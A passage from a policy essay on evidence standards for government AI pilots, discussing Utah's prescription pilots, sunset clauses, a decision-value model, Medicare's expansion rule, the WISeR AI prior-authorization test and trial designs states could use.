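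Waymo's safety record is compatible with the restriction. Waymo had only recently begun taking passengers on freeways, so most of the miles in that record were probably on city streets, and an average over all of them may not show a problem with one kind of road. California could also restrict the cars without shutting down the service, which still gives more than half a million rides a week in cities around the country. A regulator that can only approve or ban a service would have had to either ignore the incident or ban the service.

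But reversals like these depend on failures that people can see. The public may turn against a service that is safer overall, because a car driving into a construction site makes the news and a statistical improvement in safety does not. Harm from a prescription renewal may instead go unnoticed because it can look like the normal course of an illness.

Utah's newer pilots include a way to return to closer supervision. Companies in pilots like Nolla's must report a critical failure or severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to reviewing every case, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. This works only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the AI, so the audits need to look for unreported errors. The state may have to do this without federal help, since the U.S. Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the prescription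 pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Whether sunset clauses end programs

A sunset clause ends a law or program on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. Under these laws, legislators reviewed each agency before its end date. Common Cause, a citizens' group that had promoted the idea, estimated in 1982 that states had ended about one in five of the agencies they reviewed. Most of the agencies that ended were small boards with few defenders. Richard Kearney reported in *Sunset* (1990) that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took legislators a lot of time.

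Texas has kept up its sunset reviews since 1977. Out of several hundred reviews, it has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged about 50 more into others. Many other agencies survived with changes to how they work, which is probably the main benefit of the reviews. An AI program facing its sunset date is also likely to survive with amendments.

Programs do end, but often for other reasons. David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, though his count includes agencies whose work moved elsewhere. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found in *After Enactment* (2010) that federal spending programs were more likely to end when the partisan makeup of Congress had shifted since they passed. New York's chatbot loosely fits this pattern because a new mayor ended it, though both mayors had won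 office as Democrats.

None of these studies tests whether a sunset clause makes officials use evidence. States choose which programs get an end date and may pick the ones they already doubt, so a high rate of endings wouldn't prove that the clause worked. A sunset clause does reliably force a vote. That vote is more useful if the results come first, but Utah has so far set its sunset dates without regard to when its pilots finish.

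The legislature could fix this in the coming session by extending the law for one year instead of several. The next vote would then fall in early 2028, a few months after Nolla's pilot ends. The legislature could also require the office to publish each pilot's results, with a comparison group where possible, before extending that pilot. A company that wanted another year would have a reason to finish its evaluation on time.

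## How much evidence a decision to adopt needs

Even if the deadlines line up, a legislature voting on an AI program will rarely have all the evidence it wants. Whether it has enough depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

Suppose a tool is equally likely to gain a state 10 a year or lose it 8 a year, and the state would use it for five years. The table compares four ways to decide whether to adopt it. Each pilot lasts a year and costs 1, which leaves four years of use if the tool passes.

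| Choice | If the tool is good | If the tool is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for good | 50 | −40 | 5 |
| Run a pilot that always gives the right answer | 39 | −1 | 19 |
| Run a pilot that passes a bad tool half the time | 39 | −17 | 11 |
| Adopt now and drop the tool after a year if it fails | 50 | −8 | 21 |

The poor pilot is better than adopting permanently, and the state should be willing to pay up to 8 more for the accurate pilot than for the poor one. Adopting now and watching closely is the best choice, but only if officials can notice a failure and withdraw the tool. If they would do both only with probability *q*, the average for this option falls to 5 + 16*q*, and the accurate pilot is better when *q* is below 7/8.

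The case for a pilot is also stronger when a bad tool does more harm. If a bad tool loses 20 a year, adopting now and dropping it after a year is worth 15, while the accurate pilot is still worth 19. The same is true when a tool is hard to withdraw. If the state had to spend 6 on rehiring staff to replace a failed tool, adopting now would be worth 18.

The same pilot result can therefore justify one decision and not another. Out of 100 such tools, the poor pilot would pass 50 good ones and 25 bad ones, so a tool that passes has a two-thirds chance of being good. Adopting it for the remaining four years is worth

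2/3 × 40 − 1/3 × 32 = 16.

If a bad tool lost 20 a year, the expected value of adopting a tool that had passed its pilot would be zero, and with larger losses the state should refuse it. A moderately reliable pilot may be enough for a chatbot that drafts letters but not for an AI that renews prescriptions for blood thinners.

### Medicare's rule for expanding a test

Section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which Congress added in 2010, ties expansion to results. It created the CMS Innovation Center, which tests new ways of paying for and delivering care in Medicare and Medicaid. The center can start a test without showing that it will save money. To expand one, the government must meet three conditions, which CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications* quotes from the law:

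- The Secretary of HHS expects the expansion to cut spending without reducing the quality of care, or to improve quality without raising spending.
- The chief actuary of CMS certifies that the expansion would not increase net spending.
- The Secretary determines that the expansion would not deny or limit benefits.

The second condition gives a veto to the chief actuary, who has no program to defend and whom the Secretary can remove only for cause. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, officials must also change or stop any model they don't expect to save money or improve care, and must publish the evaluation of every model.

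The center launched about 50 models in its first decade, and only four had qualified for expansion by 2021. The actuary has since certified a model for hip and knee replacements, according to CMS.

The tests have also cost more than they saved. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that the center raised net federal spending by $5.4 billion between 2011 and 2020, or about 0.1% of Medicare's net spending, according to Healthcare Dive. The models cost $7.9 billion to run and reduced spending on care by $2.6 billion. CBO considered these figures quite uncertain, according to Fierce Healthcare. When the law passed, CBO had expected net savings of $2.8 billion. For 2024 to 2033, CBO's *Federal Budgetary Effects* (2023) projects that the center will roughly break even.

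These figures don't show that the rule failed. The $5.4 billion is roughly $110 million per model, and we would expect a low pass rate if most ideas for saving money don't work and the test detects that. Without the rule, HHS might have expanded some of the failed models. But some models may have lost money because of how the center designed them. When doctors and hospitals can choose whether to join a payment model, those who expect to profit are the most likely to join. *How to Reform the CMS Innovation Center* (Hammond, 2025), a proposal from the conservative think tank Paragon Health Institute, argues for a limited number of mostly mandatory tests, and for closing the center if reform fails.

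Officials also had to decide what counts as spending. People who avoid diabetes live longer and so use Medicare for longer, which could make a successful prevention program look too expensive. Patrick Conway, a senior CMS official, told the chief actuary to leave the cost of longer lives out of the calculation. This was sensible, but it could have changed the result, so a state writing a similar rule should settle such questions before its pilot starts.

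### WISeR, Medicare's test of AI in prior authorization

One of the four successful models required prior authorization (approval before treatment) for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides. It did not depend on AI, and its evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites this result as a reason to try prior authorization more widely, this time with AI.

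WISeR began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. For certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, doctors must either ask a technology company for approval beforehand or accept a review before Medicare pays the claim. The company's AI may approve a request, but a clinician must review every denial.

CMS chose states for this pilot in a better way than most AI pilots do. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) explains that CMS picked states that evaluators could compare with others in the same claims-processing region. Doctors and patients can't opt out, so the results won't depend on who volunteers. But CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists service volume among its reasons for choosing states. If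 officials favored states with heavy use, those states probably have more waste to cut, and a national program would save less per person than the pilot does.

The companies receive a share of the spending they avert. Suppose the average claim is $1,000, Medicare's usual contractors would have refused 3% of such claims anyway, and the company's share is 15%. Each denial that stands then earns it

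$1,000 × 0.97 × 0.15 = $145.50,

while an approval earns nothing. The 3% discount is a simple estimate of the counterfactual, which few state contracts include. CMS also audits decisions, cuts payments for poor quality and takes back the money when a patient or doctor wins an appeal. But if the doctor gives up after a wrong denial, the company earns as much as it would for a right one unless an audit finds the mistake.

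The formula also leaves out the cost of later care. If a patient who can't get an injection has back surgery instead, Medicare may spend more, even though the company has earned a payment for saving money. The independent evaluation is supposed to measure the total cost of care, including the surgery, and its results will inform the decision on expansion, but CMS's evaluation plan specifies no minimum saving. CMS also says it may add regions and services in later years, depending on factors such as the number of applicants, but it doesn't list good results among those factors.

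The first controlled results came in October from researchers outside CMS, who used a large database of electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country from two years before WISeR through its first six months. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Two services that CMS had planned to include but postponed showed no significant change, so a general decline in such treatments in those states probably doesn't explain the drops.

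The comparison with other states was essential. On the day WISeR began, Medicare also changed what it pays nationwide for skin substitutes, one of the products WISeR targets, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. In a before-and-after comparison, any effect of the new price would have looked like an effect of WISeR.

The drop in injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Delays probably caused some of the early drop. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies about problems in the first three months. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the promised three, and Ohio's missed an extended deadline to open its online portal. A delayed injection looks the same in the data as one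 that a doctor decided against. Doctors may also have learned how to get requests approved. Michael Barnett, who co-wrote the study, said in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that the extra work might make little difference to who gets care.

The study doesn't show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Critics have evidence of harm, but it is less systematic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of patient harm in those records. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Hanson points out that the CMS letters don't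 establish that anyone lost necessary care. Health economists at the USC Schaeffer Center think the pilot could save Medicare money. CMS could learn more by having independent doctors judge a random sample of denied requests, and by checking whether those patients later needed surgery or stronger painkillers.

Even a perfect evaluation of this design wouldn't show what the AI contributed. The six states got prior authorization, private reviewers, a new payment formula and AI at the same time, and the comparison states got none of them. The ambulance program suggests that prior authorization could have reduced use without AI. Each state also has its own company, so if Ohio does worse than Arizona, nobody will know whether the state or the company is the reason. Medicare could have addressed both problems by sending each request at random to one of two companies, or to reviewers who work without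 AI.

Congress may end the WISeR test before its evaluation is finished. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but the stopgap law that funds it expires on December 11, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

### Designs a state could use

A state can run a useful test for much less than Medicare spends.

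| Design | Main cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for access | Some people who want the tool have to wait or miss out | The effect on people who want the tool |
| Staggered rollout in random order | All offices must keep the same records from the start | The effect in ordinary offices over the first months |
| Matched comparison states | Analysts' time, if the states already keep similar data | Whether an unusually large change followed the pilot |
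| Same protocol in several states | Agreeing on shared definitions and contracts | How much the effect varies, and how common rarer harms are |
| Pass marks and stopping rules set in advance | Officials lose the freedom to reinterpret a bad result | Whether the tool met a standard that nobody adjusted afterward |

Suppose a state staggers the rollout of a benefits assistant to all 24 of its county offices. It randomly divides the offices into four groups of six and starts a new group every three months. Analysts can compare 6 offices that have the assistant with 18 that don't, then 12 with 12, then 18 with 6. After nine months every office has it and the comparison ends, so this design can't measure long-term effects.

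Analysts should compare offices that have just joined the pilot only with those still waiting to join. If staff get better with practice, the offices that started early will still be improving, so using them as the comparison would make the gains in the newer offices look too small.

**Comparison states.** A prescription pilot open to a whole state may have no untreated group. Analysts could compare the change in missed refills, for example, in that state with the change in 19 similar states without a pilot. If the pilot had no effect and every state was equally likely to improve most, the pilot state would rank first by chance one time in 20. With only four comparison states, it would rank first one time in five, which is weak evidence. This method is cheap but will miss small effects, and a pilot with a few hundred patients can't noticeably change a statewide figure.

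If ten states followed a shared protocol and each had doctors review 3,000 AI renewals, together they would have the 30,000 needed to rule out a serious mistake rate of 1 in 10,000. No state would have to pay for all the reviews, which would reduce the temptation to wait for a neighbor's results. The states would have to use the same software version and agree on what counts as a serious mistake. If one state's results were much worse, the others would learn something about where the tool fails.

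**Pass marks and stopping rules.** The agreement rates in Legion Health's contract are a good model, but a state that checks results often has to allow for chance. Suppose it judges each month's cases separately, with a rule that wrongly stops a good tool 5% of the time. Over a year, the chance of at least one false stop is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The state could set the monthly false-alarm rate at about 0.4%, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm near 5%, but it would then be slower to notice a bad tool. For tools that can cause serious injury, it may be better to accept more false alarms and treat each one as a reason to pause and investigate.

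Someone must also be responsible for applying these rules. Medicare's actuary can block an expansion that the Secretary wants, while in Utah the office that runs the sandbox also decides whether its pilots continue. A legislature could give the state auditor a similar veto over expansions.

### The case for moving faster

The most serious objection to testing is that people who could benefit have to wait. In the opening example, the accurate pilot gives up an average of 5 in benefits during its year, avoids 4 in losses and costs 1 to run, so its net value is 2 lower than that of adopting now and watching closely. If officials had good reason to think the tool 90% likely to work, the gap would be about 9, and insisting on a pilot would be a mistake.

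Officials should be careful about claiming that much confidence. Only about 8% of Medicare's payment models had qualified for expansion by 2021. If a tool in the example had an 8% chance of being good, adopting it at once would lose about 3 on average, while running the accurate pilot first would gain about 2. Many AI tools probably have better odds than the payment models did, but the people who designed those models also expected them to work.

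Testing also causes no extra delay where a state can't serve everyone at once, as with the welfare programs in California and Florida. Delay is a stronger objection for Utah's prescription service, which could enroll everyone immediately and might help people who have no doctor. Utah could admit people without a doctor right away and use a lottery for everyone else, but it would then learn less about the people who need the service most.

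Trials can still inform adoption decisions despite another objection, that AI improves faster than trials finish. Trials can be short, like the one in Sierra Leone, and some findings, such as whether students open an AI tutor or clerks check an AI tool's answers, last longer than a software version. Old evidence can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, so a state that rejected a tool in 2025 because it made too many mistakes should test the current version before rejecting it again.

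Governments adopt most policies on much less evidence than this. They change library opening hours without running trials, and Congress made Medicaid work requirements national after a discouraging result in Arkansas. A governor who buys a cheap drafting tool because staff like it can give that as the reason, without claiming that a pilot proved its value.

The usual standard of evidence differs between fields. A new drug normally needs controlled trials before doctors can prescribe it, and doctors need years of supervised training before they can prescribe alone. Asking for controlled evidence before an AI prescribes without a doctor's approval fits what states and the federal government already expect in medicine.
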